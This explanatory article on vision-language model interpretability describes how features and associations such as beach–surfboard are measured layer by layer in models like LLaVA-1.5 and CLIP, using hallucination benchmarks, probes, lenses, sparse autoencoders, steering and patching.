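# How Visual and Semantic Associations Form Across Layers in Vision-Language Models

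## What is a vision-language model, and what is an association inside one?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input. Most VLMs in everyday use also write text, for example to caption a photograph, answer a question about it, or follow an instruction that refers to it. In the textbook *From Pixels to Prompts*, Vo (2026) names three parts that recur across designs: an encoder that turns the image into vectors (lists of numbers), a language model, and a mechanism that lets the language model use those vectors.

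A vision-language model is trained on very large numbers of pictures and sentences, and its weights come to reflect which things tend to go together. A photograph of an empty beach may then produce an internal signal for a surfboard, even though the photograph doesn't contain one. Researchers have looked for such signals layer by layer and tested whether they affect the model's answer. Their terms vary from paper to paper, so this section defines a few, starting with the model.

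### From photograph to next word

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, a family of small open-weight models (anyone can download and inspect the trained network). A good deal of the research on the internals of VLMs uses LLaVA. LLaVA-1.5-7B, the version with about seven billion parameters, has a 24-layer vision encoder and a 32-layer language model, Vicuna, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026). "Layer 20" could therefore refer to a layer in either component.

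Suppose a vision-language model is given a photograph of a man on a beach, with no surfboard in it, and the question "What is in this picture?" *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes how the photograph is processed. For LLaVA-1.5, software crops it to a square, resizes it to 336 by 336 pixels and divides it into a 24 by 24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 pixels on a side. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) had shown that a transformer, the standard architecture of language models, can classify images well when it receives them as a sequence of patches.

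The vision encoder, which comes from a model called CLIP, turns each of the image's 576 patches into a vector and passes the vectors through its layers. Attention in these layers lets each position take in information from all the others. The vector for a patch of sand can therefore carry information about the sea at the far side of the frame before it reaches the language model.

The projector then maps each of these vectors into the space of the language model's word vectors. In the first LLaVA, this was one matrix multiplication, H = W·Z, where Z is the encoder's output, W the learned matrix and H the resulting visual tokens. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced the matrix with a two-layer network in LLaVA-1.5 (*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*). *X-LLaVA* (2024) gives the input width as 1,024 numbers and the output width as 5,120, the word-vector size of the 13-billion-parameter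 Vicuna. A visual token therefore has the same shape as a word vector, but it need not correspond to any word.

The visual tokens go in front of the question's word tokens, and the language model processes the whole row as one sequence. The vector at position *i* after layer *l* is a hidden state, and every layer updates it by addition:

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

Here *a* is what attention brings in and *f* is the output of a small feed-forward network. Each layer adds to the old vector rather than simply replacing it, so the sum can contain signals for more than one concept. In the language model, each position attends only to itself and to earlier positions. When the picture comes before the question, the question therefore cannot change the hidden states at the image positions.

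After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the final position by an output matrix with one column per vocabulary entry and converts the scores into probabilities. It picks a word (strictly a token, which may be a piece of a word), appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{image}, \text{question}) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid \text{image}, \text{question}, x_{<i})$$

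The language prior is what the model predicts from the text alone, without the image. For example, after the words "a man standing on a beach holding a", the model already gives some continuations a higher probability than others.

Liu and colleagues trained the first LLaVA in two stages. They first trained only the projector, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, and then trained the projector and the language model together, on 158,000 examples of instructions and answers. The encoder stayed frozen throughout, so any association inside it comes from its own earlier training.

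In that earlier training, described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021), CLIP's two separate networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, learned from 400 million image–text pairs. For a batch of N pairs, training raises the cosine similarity (how nearly two vectors point the same way) of the N true pairings and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. Each batch held 32,768 pairs, which makes more than a billion false pairings. CLIP cannot write a sentence, because it only turns a picture into one vector and a text into another, then compares the two. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) accordingly treats contrastive models like CLIP and generative ones like LLaVA as separate families. An association in CLIP can appear in the image encoder's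 layers, or as a high score for a caption that is merely related to the picture, but not as competition between concepts over the next word, since CLIP doesn't predict one.

### Features, co-activation and association

A feature is a direction or a single unit in a model's hidden states that responds to a recognisable property or concept. If *v* is the direction for "surfboard", the feature's activation is roughly the dot product of *v* with the hidden state, which is large when the hidden state points along *v* and near zero when it does not. Finding *v* is a separate research problem with several competing tools.

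Two features co-activate when they are active on the same input more often than chance predicts. Suppose a beach feature is active on 5 per cent of a set of photographs and a surfboard feature on 2 per cent. If the two were independent, both would be active on 0.1 per cent of the photographs, so any rate clearly above that is co-activation.

An association is a learned link by which evidence for one concept raises the activation of another. Co-activation alone cannot establish such a link. Real beaches often have surfboards on them, so a model with two independent detectors, one for sand and sea and one for boards, would show both features active together simply because both objects were in the picture. A better test uses pictures without surfboards and checks whether the surfboard feature is more active on empty beaches than on empty car parks. Even if it clearly is, some doubt remains,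 because a distant wave can look like a board. To remove that doubt, researchers have to intervene on the image or on the hidden states.

Neo and colleagues encountered the same problem when they studied where in the picture LLaVA gets its information about an object. They needed photographs in which the model relies on the object itself, so they made a copy of each candidate with the object masked by noise. They kept a photograph only if the model named the object in the original but not in the copy. The photographs they discarded because the model could name the object from context alone are the interesting ones for studying associations.

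### Five ways of being related

"Related" covers a good deal, and an experiment on one relation may reveal little about another.

Visual likeness links things that produce similar pixels, such as a lemon and a tennis ball, even if nothing else connects them. People also confuse things that look alike. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) rechecked the human labels on a widely used set of photographs and found parsley labelled as broccoli and a kite over someone's shoulder labelled as an umbrella.

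Two concepts can be associated because they belong to the same category, like a dog and a cat, or because they appear in the same scene, like a beach and a surfboard. Psycholinguists call the first relation taxonomic similarity and the second thematic relatedness. *Disentangling Similarity and Relatedness in Topic Models* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with coffee. Coffee is similar to beer because both are drinks, and one word can often replace the other. It is nothing like a mug, but the two are related because they play complementary roles in the same event. On 659 word pairs that people had rated for both relations, closeness in WordNet, a hand-built tree of categories, correlated at 0.62 with rated similarity and at −0.37 with rated relatedness. Cosine similarity between the word vectors of BERT, an older language model, correlated weakly and almost equally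 with both (0.23 and 0.24). So we may learn very little from the closeness of two vectors about which relation produced it.

A typical property links an object to an attribute, as with bananas and yellow. Trott gives two more examples in *Vision-language models (VLMs), explained (pt. 2)*: the four legs of a horse and the eight rows of a chessboard. These links are useful to experimenters because a picture can contradict them outright, as a picture of a green banana does. The link between beaches and surfboards is different, because a picture of an empty beach only lacks a surfboard.

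Social stereotypes, such as the link between "nurse" and "woman", may well work by the same mechanism as typical properties. They deserve a separate name because they concern people, and a pattern that holds on average does not justify misdescribing someone in a photograph.

The relations overlap in practice. Dogs and cats look somewhat alike, belong to the same category and appear in the same living rooms, so an experiment on that pair alone cannot show which relation it has measured. In *What Makes LVLMs Hallucinate Less?*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) distinguish between errors that follow from what usually appears together and errors that follow from visual resemblance. They edit their test images differently for each type.

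Binding, unlike association, means keeping track of which property belongs to which object in the present image. If an image shows a green banana beside a yellow lemon, the learned association between bananas and yellow makes a model more likely to treat the banana as yellow, and binding is needed to keep "yellow" with the lemon. Trott describes pairs of captions that researchers used to train CLIP further. In one pair, the first caption has a horse eating grass while a zebra drinks water, and the second swaps the animals. Both captions contain the same words with the same associations among them, so a model can tell which one fits the picture only by binding each animal to what it is doing.

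### Object hallucination and its two standard tests

Object hallucination means reporting an object that is not in the image. The term is older than LLaVA. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) studied an earlier generation of captioning systems, and one of its example captions reads "A man standing on a beach holding a surfboard."

To count such errors they devised CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which has two versions:

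$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

The test covers the 80 object classes of MSCOCO, a collection of annotated photographs. A program finds those objects in the caption, using a list of synonyms so that "player" counts as "person", and checks them against both the image's object labels and the captions people wrote for it. One system described a woman on a cell phone "sitting on a bench" where there was no bench. That caption mentions three objects, one of them invented, so its CHAIR<sub>i</sub> is 0.33 and its CHAIR<sub>s</sub> is 1.

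A model's CHAIR score depends on how much it writes. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) asked the original LLaVA for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description". The share of captions with an invented object rose from 32.7 to 62.7 per cent. Because a model can also improve its score by saying less, *Attention-space Contrastive Guidance for Efficient Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (2026) reports alongside CHAIR an F1 score, which also penalises omissions.

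Li and colleagues proposed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) as a steadier alternative. It consists of questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?" The usual version has 500 MSCOCO photographs with six questions each, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are not. The absent objects come from one of three procedures, which give three sets of 3,000 questions:

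- In the random set they are any absent objects.
- In the popular set they are the absent objects most frequent in the whole collection.
- In the adversarial set they are the absent objects that most often accompany the ones actually present, such as a keyboard when the picture shows a laptop and a mouse.

The adversarial set is the closest thing in common use to a behavioural test of shared-scene associations, but it ranks objects by how often they appear with other labelled objects. "Beach" is not among the 80 classes, so sand and sea do not directly affect which question is chosen.

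POPE's main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of yes answers that are right) with recall (the share of present objects that get a yes). A model that always answers yes scores 66.7 per cent, so that is the baseline for comparison. Researchers usually also report the share of yes answers.

The labels have faults too. Neuhaus and Hein found that 9.3 per cent of the questions labelled "yes" should have been labelled "no", and that another 13.8 per cent were ambiguous. Of the adversarial questions labelled "no", 2.2 per cent were labelled wrongly and 7.3 per cent were ambiguous, partly because annotators had missed objects that usually appear with others in the image. Some apparent hallucinations are therefore correct answers. Of the 17 models they tested, InternVL2.5-26B had the best average F1 on the original labels but fell to tenth on the corrected ones. Many models also score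 above 90 per cent on both kinds of question, so the scores barely distinguish them. Researchers still rely on both tests. *When Instruction-Visual Binding Weakens* (November 2026), for example, uses POPE and CHAIR on LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, two models from 2023.

Both tests score only the model's output. A false "yes" to the surfboard question might come from an association with the beach, a wave that looked like a board, or a general tendency to say yes, and the score is the same in each case.

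### The hypothesis

Much of the work on associations draws on a shared account of how they unfold. In this account, concepts related to the image become active together in the middle layers of the language model, including some that the image does not show. At some later layer, one concept's signal becomes stronger than the others' and remains the strongest until the output. No single study establishes the whole sequence, but many test part of it, most of them on small open-weight models.

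Dominance also means different things for different relations. At most one of "lemon" and "tennis ball" can correctly identify a single yellow object. "Beach" and "surfboard" could both describe the same image and compete only for the next position in the sentence, so a model might keep both active to the end and mention them one after the other. Evidence that one interpretation of an ambiguous object becomes dominant would not show that the model suppresses concepts associated with a scene.

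Several results would count against the hypothesis. The winning concept might be the strongest from the first layer where it is readable, with no earlier period of shared activity. Related concepts might appear only in the last layers, as candidate words. Or the shared activity might exist only in averages, with "lemon" active on some images and "tennis ball" on others, but never both on the same image.

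## How can associations be measured inside a model?

To test the hypothesis, researchers must measure how strongly "surfboard" is active after each layer while a model processes an empty beach. A hidden state in LLaVA-1.5-7B is a list of 4,096 unlabeled numbers, so they need a direction in this 4,096-dimensional space to represent "surfboard". Most methods differ in how they find that direction, and a badly chosen one can contain an association that the model does not have.

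### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label from a hidden state. A researcher runs labelled photographs through the model, records the hidden state *h* after one layer, and fits a weight vector *w* and an offset *b* on part of the data:

$$p(\text{surfboard} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

The probe's accuracy on the remaining photographs measures how well it can separate the two groups at that layer, and repeating the procedure at every layer gives a curve of accuracy by layer. The method requires separate labels and classifiers for each concept, which Lin and colleagues consider its main drawback.

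A worse problem for studying associations is that the probe can learn them from the photographs the researcher chose to train it on. If those photographs show surfboards mostly on beaches, the probe can reach high accuracy by detecting sand and sea, and it will then predict "surfboard" on an empty beach. Balanced labels help, with as many empty beaches as beaches with surfboards, and some surfboards in garages.

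A probe can also succeed by memorising, because with 4,096 weights it can fit many arbitrary groupings. A control task provides a baseline for its accuracy. The researcher gives each kind of object a fixed random label (every dog is an "A", every bicycle a "B") and trains the same type of probe to predict it. The probe can learn these labels only by memorising which object has which.

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

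If a probe scores 90 per cent on the real task and 85 per cent on a control task, the 90 per cent is weak evidence about how the model organises the concept.

Another safeguard is to test the probe only on words that were absent from its training data. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, did this with three text-only models. Their probes sorted word pairs into synonyms, antonyms, more general terms, more specific terms and unrelated words. At the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy was 98 per cent for antonyms and 74 per cent for synonyms.

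They also computed an average layer for each relation, weighted by the probe's accuracy *a* at each layer *l*:

$$\text{centre of mass} = \frac{\sum_l l \, a_l}{\sum_l a_l}$$

The centre of a probe's accuracy across layers cannot show on its own that the signal is concentrated in the middle layers, because a probe that performed equally well at every layer would also have its centre exactly in the middle. One study found the centre near the middle of the network for every relation and model, and concluded that most of the signal sits in the middle layers. But accuracy at the best layer was mostly only 2 to 7 percentage points above the average, so supporting that conclusion requires looking at the accuracy at every layer.

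### The logit lens

The logit lens requires no labels and no training. It applies the model's output matrix to hidden states from before the last layer. If *u<sub>w</sub>* is the column for word *w*, the score at position *i* after layer *l* is

$$s_i^{l}(w) = u_w \cdot h_i^{l}$$

apart from a rescaling step that most models apply first. The result is a ranking of the whole vocabulary for each image patch at each layer.

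A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist introduced the lens in 2020 for text-only models, and by 2024 researchers were applying it to visual tokens. Neo and colleagues found that the hidden states at LLaVA-1.5's image positions became increasingly readable as words for what the picture showed, although nobody had trained the model to put words there. Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, turned the readings into a score, which they called internal confidence. For an object *o* it is the highest probability that any visual token gives to the object's name at any layer:

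$$c_o = \max_{l,\,i} \; \text{softmax}(s_i^{l})_o$$

Jiang and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP caption 5,000 photographs, and the score was generally higher for objects in the picture than for absent ones. The score can help detect hallucinated objects, but it is a poor guide to the order in which associations form, because taking the maximum discards the layer where it occurred. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the score is the highest of 18,432 values (576 visual tokens times 32 layers), so one stray patch can determine it. The absent objects were also sampled at random, so the comparison does not test whether related absent objects score higher than unrelated ones.

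*Beyond Logit Lens* (Phukan, Divyansh and colleagues, 2025) tested the same score on other kinds of error, using Qwen2-VL-7B and InternLM-XComposer2-VL-7B. For attributes such as colour, for comparisons and for spatial relations, it detected wrong answers barely better than random scores. On attributes in Qwen2-VL-7B, mean average precision (a measure of how well a score ranks the cases) was 0.830, against 0.812 for random scores. The paper attributes this to the output matrix, whose word vectors don't depend on context. If a model answers that a ball is blue, the lens can detect blue in the picture, but the blue may belong to the sky. The lens also works poorly for names that span several tokens. Replacing the output matrix with the hidden states of the model's own answer, taken from a middle layer, raised mean average precision on attributes to 0.911.

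Sometimes the top-ranked words have little to do with the picture. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) found that in layers 26 to 28 of the language model it examined, the lens decoded some image patches as commas, articles and prepositions. After a direction common to text in general was removed, the lens decoded the same kind of patch as "bench", "refrigerator" and "deck". In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) describe a patch containing the printed word "couch", which the logit lens decoded as "potato". That is an association of a sort, but it concerns which word comes next in a phrase. A "surfboard" reading on a patch of sand might have a similar origin.

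The lens also relies on a direction having the same meaning at every layer. This is roughly true near the output and less true in earlier layers, so a concept may be present well before the lens can detect it. Words that seem to emerge in the middle layers may only have become detectable there.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens corrects for the change of coordinates between layers. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) summarises the research for general readers, and the full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, gives the derivation. Suppose someone slightly changes the hidden state at position *t* after layer *l*. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final hidden states at that position and at later ones. For small changes the relationship is approximately linear, and a matrix of derivatives,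 the Jacobian, describes it. The researchers averaged this matrix over positions and over a thousand prompts:

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{l,\,t}}\right] \qquad\qquad s^{l}(w) = u_w \cdot (J_l \, h^{l})$$

The score estimates how strongly a hidden state tends to make the model output *w*, now or later, across many contexts. Replacing *J<sub>l</sub>* with the identity matrix gives the logit lens. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two lenses agreed closely in the last several layers. The Jacobian lens also recovered readable words at earlier layers where the logit lens did not, though its readings were still mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model. The advantage may be small in LLaVA-1.5-7B. *Reading and editing the visual workspace of a vision-language model* tested 39 photographs and got essentially the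 same result from both lenses in the language model.

An alternative, the tuned lens, uses a linear map at each layer, trained to reproduce the model's final output. Anthropic's researchers found that it tends to show the answer early and miss the intermediate concepts. In a test of the hypothesis, that would make the winning concept look dominant too early and hide a period when concepts are active together. In its basic form, the Jacobian lens covers only concepts that are a single token in the vocabulary. It would also miss an association that influences later layers without making any word more likely.

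### Nearest neighbours among captions

Krojer and colleagues developed *LatentLens* to compare visual tokens with words in context. They ran 2.99 million captions through a language model and stored the hidden states of the words at eight layers. For each visual token, the method finds the five stored states with the highest cosine similarity to it and returns the captions they came from. For instance, a patch of a clock tower matched the word "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks".

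GPT-5 then judged whether any of the five descriptions fitted the patch or its surroundings, and its judgements agreed substantially with those of human annotators (Cohen's κ = 0.68). By this standard, 68 per cent of visual tokens were interpretable on average across 15 VLMs and all the layers studied. The figure was 24 per cent with the logit lens and 32 per cent when tokens were compared with the model's input word vectors.

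The judge's "interpretable" label covers descriptions of things visible in the patch, elsewhere in the image, or only conceptually related to the patch. The total therefore mixes what the model detected with what it may have associated, so a study of associations would need a separate count for each category. The stored captions also limit what the method can find. If most captions about sand mention surfers, the neighbours of a sand patch will tend to mention surfers too.

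A further fault emerged in November 2026. For three models, including Qwen2-VL-7B, the share of interpretable tokens had dropped sharply at some layers. Krojer and colleagues traced the drops to "hub neighbours", a few stored states that are the nearest match for most visual tokens whatever the image shows. Standardising each dimension removed the hubs, and the share then stayed at roughly 50 to 80 per cent across all layers. Without the correction, researchers could easily have mistaken the drop for a real change in how these models process images. Krojer and colleagues did not test whether any of the neighbours they found affect a model's answers.

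### Concept vectors and sparse autoencoders

The simplest way to estimate a concept vector is to subtract one average from another:

$$v_{\text{surfboard}} = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{surfboard}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{no surfboard})$$

The difference contains everything that distinguishes the two sets of photographs. If most of the surfboard photographs show a beach and most of the others don't, *v* points partly towards "beach", and an empty beach will score high on "surfboard" even if the model doesn't associate the two. Subtracting empty beaches from beaches with surfboards gives a vector that depends less on the beach.

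A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions without labels. It is a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a list of feature activations *z*, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the hidden state from them. The simplest version, as Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) set it out in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, is

$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\top}(h - b)\big) \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\top} z + b \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

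The first term of the loss penalises bad reconstruction and the second penalises feature activity. The dictionary can have many more features than the hidden state has dimensions. Researchers name a feature afterwards by looking at the images that activate it most.

Pach and colleagues usually kept about 20 active features per vector. In one comparison, these explained 66.8 per cent of the variance. The unexplained third could well include weak associations. For example, if "surfboard" is the thirtieth strongest feature for an image of an empty beach, the autoencoder will set it to zero.

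A concept may also have different directions in images and in text. In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) trained separate autoencoders on image embeddings and caption embeddings from four contrastive models, including CLIP and SigLIP2. They paired features that were active together on matching photographs and captions. The two features in a pair generally pointed in different directions, even when their correlation was 0.8 or more. Co-activation is a doubtful sign of shared meaning, though, since an image feature for beaches and a text feature for surfboards could also be active together. Their second check, which matched features using human labels for 65 object categories, is more convincing. The mean cosine distance between the image and text directions was 0.511, an angle of about 61 degrees.

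Their analysis explains why a single autoencoder splits such a concept in two. If the image direction and the text direction have a cosine similarity of ρ, one shared feature loses (1 − ρ)/2 of the squared signal, or about a quarter at that angle, while two separate features lose nothing. When an autoencoder has too few features, it can instead merge directions that lie close together, even if they represent different concepts.

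Either effect could distort measurements of an association. A surfboard feature found in captions may stay inactive on photographs of surfboards, and a feature that merges beaches with surfboards would look like a perfect association between the two. Lee and colleagues studied the final embeddings of contrastive models, so the angle may differ in LLaVA's language-model layers.

### Representational similarity analysis

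Representational similarity analysis, which comes from neuroscience, does without a direction for each concept. The researcher takes one hidden state per image and computes the distance between every two images. A second set of distances for the same images comes from somewhere else, such as human ratings or another layer. The result is the rank correlation between the two sets:

$$D_{ij} = 1 - \cos(h_i, h_j) \qquad\qquad \text{RSA} = \text{Spearman}\big(D^{\text{model}}_{i<j},\; D^{\text{human}}_{i<j}\big)$$

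The comparison uses distances rather than coordinates, so it works between models whose hidden states differ in length, and between models and people. A hundred images give 4,950 distances, but each image contributes to 99 of them, so the distances are not independent. Researchers therefore estimate the correlation expected by chance by shuffling the images in one set and recomputing the correlation many times.

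A high correlation may come from a few broad distinctions. If animals are far from vehicles in both human judgments and the model, the overall correlation can be fairly high even when pairs like beach and surfboard contribute nothing to it. A short distance between beach and surfboard would also be hard to interpret, because photographs of both tend to contain a lot of blue water.

### Counting co-activation

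Suppose a researcher has a beach feature and a surfboard feature and runs 10,000 images through the model. (The numbers are invented.) The beach feature is active on 400 images, the surfboard feature on 200, and both on 80. If they were independent, both would be active on 400 × 200 / 10,000 = 8 images. The ratio of the two figures is called the lift:

$$\text{lift} = \frac{P(\text{beach and surfboard})}{P(\text{beach}) \times P(\text{surfboard})} = \frac{80}{8} = 10$$

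A lift of 10 looks impressive, but it may only reflect the fact that surfboards are often on beaches. The researcher therefore drops the 180 images that show a surfboard:

| Images without a surfboard | Number | Surfboard feature active | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beach feature active | 320 | 16 | 5.0% |
| Beach feature inactive | 9,500 | 48 | 0.5% |

Surfboards cannot explain the activity in this comparison, yet the surfboard feature is still active ten times as often when the beach feature is active. This is evidence of an association, whereas the first comparison would have given much the same result without one. If the surfboard feature had been active on 0.5 per cent of empty beaches, the same rate as elsewhere, the two features would have been active together on about 66 images and the lift would still have been nearly 9.

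The evidence comes from only 16 images, which should be checked by eye for unlabelled boards and board-shaped waves. The counts also depend on the threshold for calling a feature active, so they are worth repeating at several thresholds.

### Steering

In steering, researchers add a concept vector to the hidden states while the model runs:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

A negative α suppresses the concept. The most direct test of the beach association would be to add the beach vector to the model's activations for pictures of something else and measure the surfboard feature at later layers. This test works only if the beach vector does not already encode surfboards.

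Pach and colleagues steered LLaVA-1.5-7B by fixing the activation of one SAE feature at every visual token from the vision encoder. They gave the model a blank white image, asked for a love poem and varied the activation of a feature for pencils. As they raised it, the poem first took on attributes of pencils and then became entirely about pencils.

They then compared SAE features with difference-of-means vectors for 100 concepts. Both removed an unwanted concept from descriptions about 64 per cent of the time. Descriptions of unrelated images stayed correct in 81.4 per cent of cases with the SAE features, but in only 38.7 per cent with the difference-of-means vectors, which is consistent with those vectors carrying more than the intended concept. However, an SAE feature for golden retrievers could make LLaVA mention any sort of dog, and some features that reliably detected a concept had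 no clear effect on the output.

The strength of the intervention matters too. To remove an object from a caption, Jiang and colleagues subtracted its text vector *t* from the visual tokens that had a positive component along it:

$$h \leftarrow h - \alpha \, \frac{h \cdot t}{\lVert t \rVert^2} \, t$$

In LLaVA, subtracting α times the hidden state's component along *t* eliminated 86.0 per cent of the hallucinated objects but only 6.9 per cent of the real ones. Setting α = 1 removes the component exactly, but the experiment used α = 3.5, which leaves the hidden state pointing away from the object. The captions therefore responded to that direction, but we can't tell from this result what effect the weak natural signal had by itself. A fairer test would use strengths that occur with ordinary photographs.

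### Activation patching

Activation patching copies hidden states from one run of the model into another. Take a photograph of a beach with a surfboard and an edited copy without it. The researcher runs both, repeats the run on the edited copy with one hidden state from the original in place, and measures how far the output moves back. If *m* is the score for "surfboard" minus the score for some alternative, then

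$$\text{effect} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{edited}}}{m_{\text{original}} - m_{\text{edited}}}$$

If *m* is 3 for the original, −1 for the edited copy and 2 after patching, the effect is 0.75. Repeating this for every layer and position shows where the information matters. Measuring an association requires a different pair of photographs, such as an empty beach and an empty car park. We then patch hidden states from the beach into the car park and check whether the score for "surfboard" rises.

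Mean ablation tests whether a model needs particular hidden states by replacing them with an average. In LLaVA-1.5, Neo and colleagues ablated the visual tokens at an object's location and their immediate neighbours, about 33 of the 576. The model then failed on 87 per cent of the open questions about the object that it had previously answered correctly. When they instead ablated the few visual tokens with unusually large values, which some researchers thought summarised the whole image, it failed on 3 per cent.

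Information can be sufficient for an effect without being necessary. Diera and Scherp inserted SAE features for a semantic relation into unrelated word pairs, and deleted them from pairs that had the relation. In Llama 3.1 8B, the "more general term" relation was easy to create but hard to remove, probably because the model stores it in several places. An ablation may therefore have no effect because other copies of the information remain. Diera and Scherp measured both effects on their probe, not on the model's output, so the results cannot show that the model uses the features.

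Copying a whole hidden state also transfers everything else in it. A narrower patch exchanges two concepts and leaves the rest alone. If the columns of *V* are the vectors for the two concepts and *c* holds the hidden state's coordinates along them, the patched state is

$$h' = h + V\big(\text{swap}(c) - c\big)$$

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to think of a sport and name it. The model answered "Soccer", but when the researchers swapped the soccer and rugby vectors, it answered "Rugby". Across many such trials, swapping vectors from the Jacobian lens put the new word among the model's top five candidates 88 per cent of the time. The researchers also split ordinary concept vectors, estimated from averages, into a part that the lens could express and a remainder. Swapping the first part,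 which held only 6 to 7 per cent of the vector's variance, succeeded in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the remainder.

### Information that can be decoded and information the model uses

The remainder still differed from concept to concept, so a probe could presumably have decoded the sport from it, yet it had almost no influence on the answer. All the reading methods can show that a hidden state contains information about a concept, but not whether a later layer uses it. A faint surfboard signal for an image of an empty beach could cause a hallucination or never reach the output.

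The gap can be large even for things that are in the picture. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of an object in a photograph. When a model answered wrongly, they checked whether a probe could still find the right answer at the visual tokens. The probe uses logit-lens rankings to measure how many competing words rank below the correct one at each layer, and a classifier combines these measurements across layers.

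Such a probe makes mistakes of its own, so they derived bounds on the share μ of errors in which the model had encoded the evidence. They repeated the test on images where the evidence was easier to see (with a box around the object, for example) and on images where it was harder to see (with the object blurred):

$$1 - \frac{P(\text{not found})}{P(\text{not found, harder image})} \;\le\; \mu \;\le\; \frac{P(\text{found})}{P(\text{found, easier image})}$$

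All four probabilities refer to the images on which the model made an error. Suppose the probe finds the evidence in 80 per cent of these images, 95 per cent of their easier versions and 10 per cent of their harder versions. Then μ lies between 1 − 0.20/0.90 = 0.78 and 0.80/0.95 = 0.84. These bounds assume that when the evidence is present, the probe finds it at least as often as in the easier versions, and that when the evidence is absent, the probe fails to find it at least as often as in the harder versions.

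This method detected the evidence in 84.4 per cent of LLaVA's errors and 70.0 per cent of Qwen's, with lower bounds of 77.5 and 61.0 per cent. Veikherman and colleagues then increased the models' attention to the object's region. This corrected errors twice as often when the probe had detected the evidence as when it had not.

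## What does the vision encoder associate before language enters?

In LLaVA, the vision encoder processes the photograph of the empty beach before the model combines it with the question. If the encoder already responds to sand and sea partly as it would to a surfboard, the visual tokens carry that association into the language model.

"Before language" is a slightly misleading phrase for CLIP, because its training used captions. DINOv2 and ViT-MAE are useful comparisons because they learned from images alone. DINOv2 learns by self-distillation, using its own outputs as training targets, and ViT-MAE learns to fill in masked patches. An association that appears in all three encoders doesn't need captions to form.

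### From colours to scenes

In *From Colors to Classes* (2025), Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues labelled individual units in four encoders with the same 12-layer design: CLIP, DINOv2, ViT-MAE and a transformer trained to classify images. They used the method from Oikarinen and Weng's *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which finds the photographs that activate a unit most, then uses CLIP to pick the word that best fits them from a list of 20,000 common English words.

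In all four encoders, colour words were the largest group of labels in the first layer and had almost disappeared by the last. Words for textures and materials were common in the early and middle layers, and words for objects, animals and plants dominated the late ones. The number of different labels also grew, from fewer than 100 in an early layer to roughly twice as many in a late one. Many units in the early layers shared the same label (19 units in the first layer of the image classifier were labelled "green").

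Unlike the other models, CLIP had many late-layer units labelled with activities, such as golf, fishing or cooking. They made up about a quarter of the labelled units in those layers. Dorszewski and colleagues suggest that captions could explain this, since they often describe what people are doing. A "fishing" unit presumably responds to a mixture of rods, boats and water, which look nothing alike but occur in the same scenes. We can't tell from the label whether it would also respond to a lake with nobody fishing. The labels also cover fewer than half of the 768 units in each layer, because the analysis dropped units whose best word was a poor fit.

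Two other studies of CLIP found much the same order. *Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo et al., 2025) matched concept words to the layers of CLIP ViT-B/16 on eight image collections. Colours and textures peaked at layers 2 to 5 of 12, and objects and activities at layers 9 to 12. Its categories came from *CLIP-Dissect*, so this is not a fully independent check. *VisualScratchpad* (Lim, Choi et al., 2026) used sparse autoencoders on layers 2, 6, 10, 14, 18 and 22 (counting from zero) of the 24-layer CLIP ViT-L. With depth, the features went from colours and simple textures to objects and then to whole scenes.

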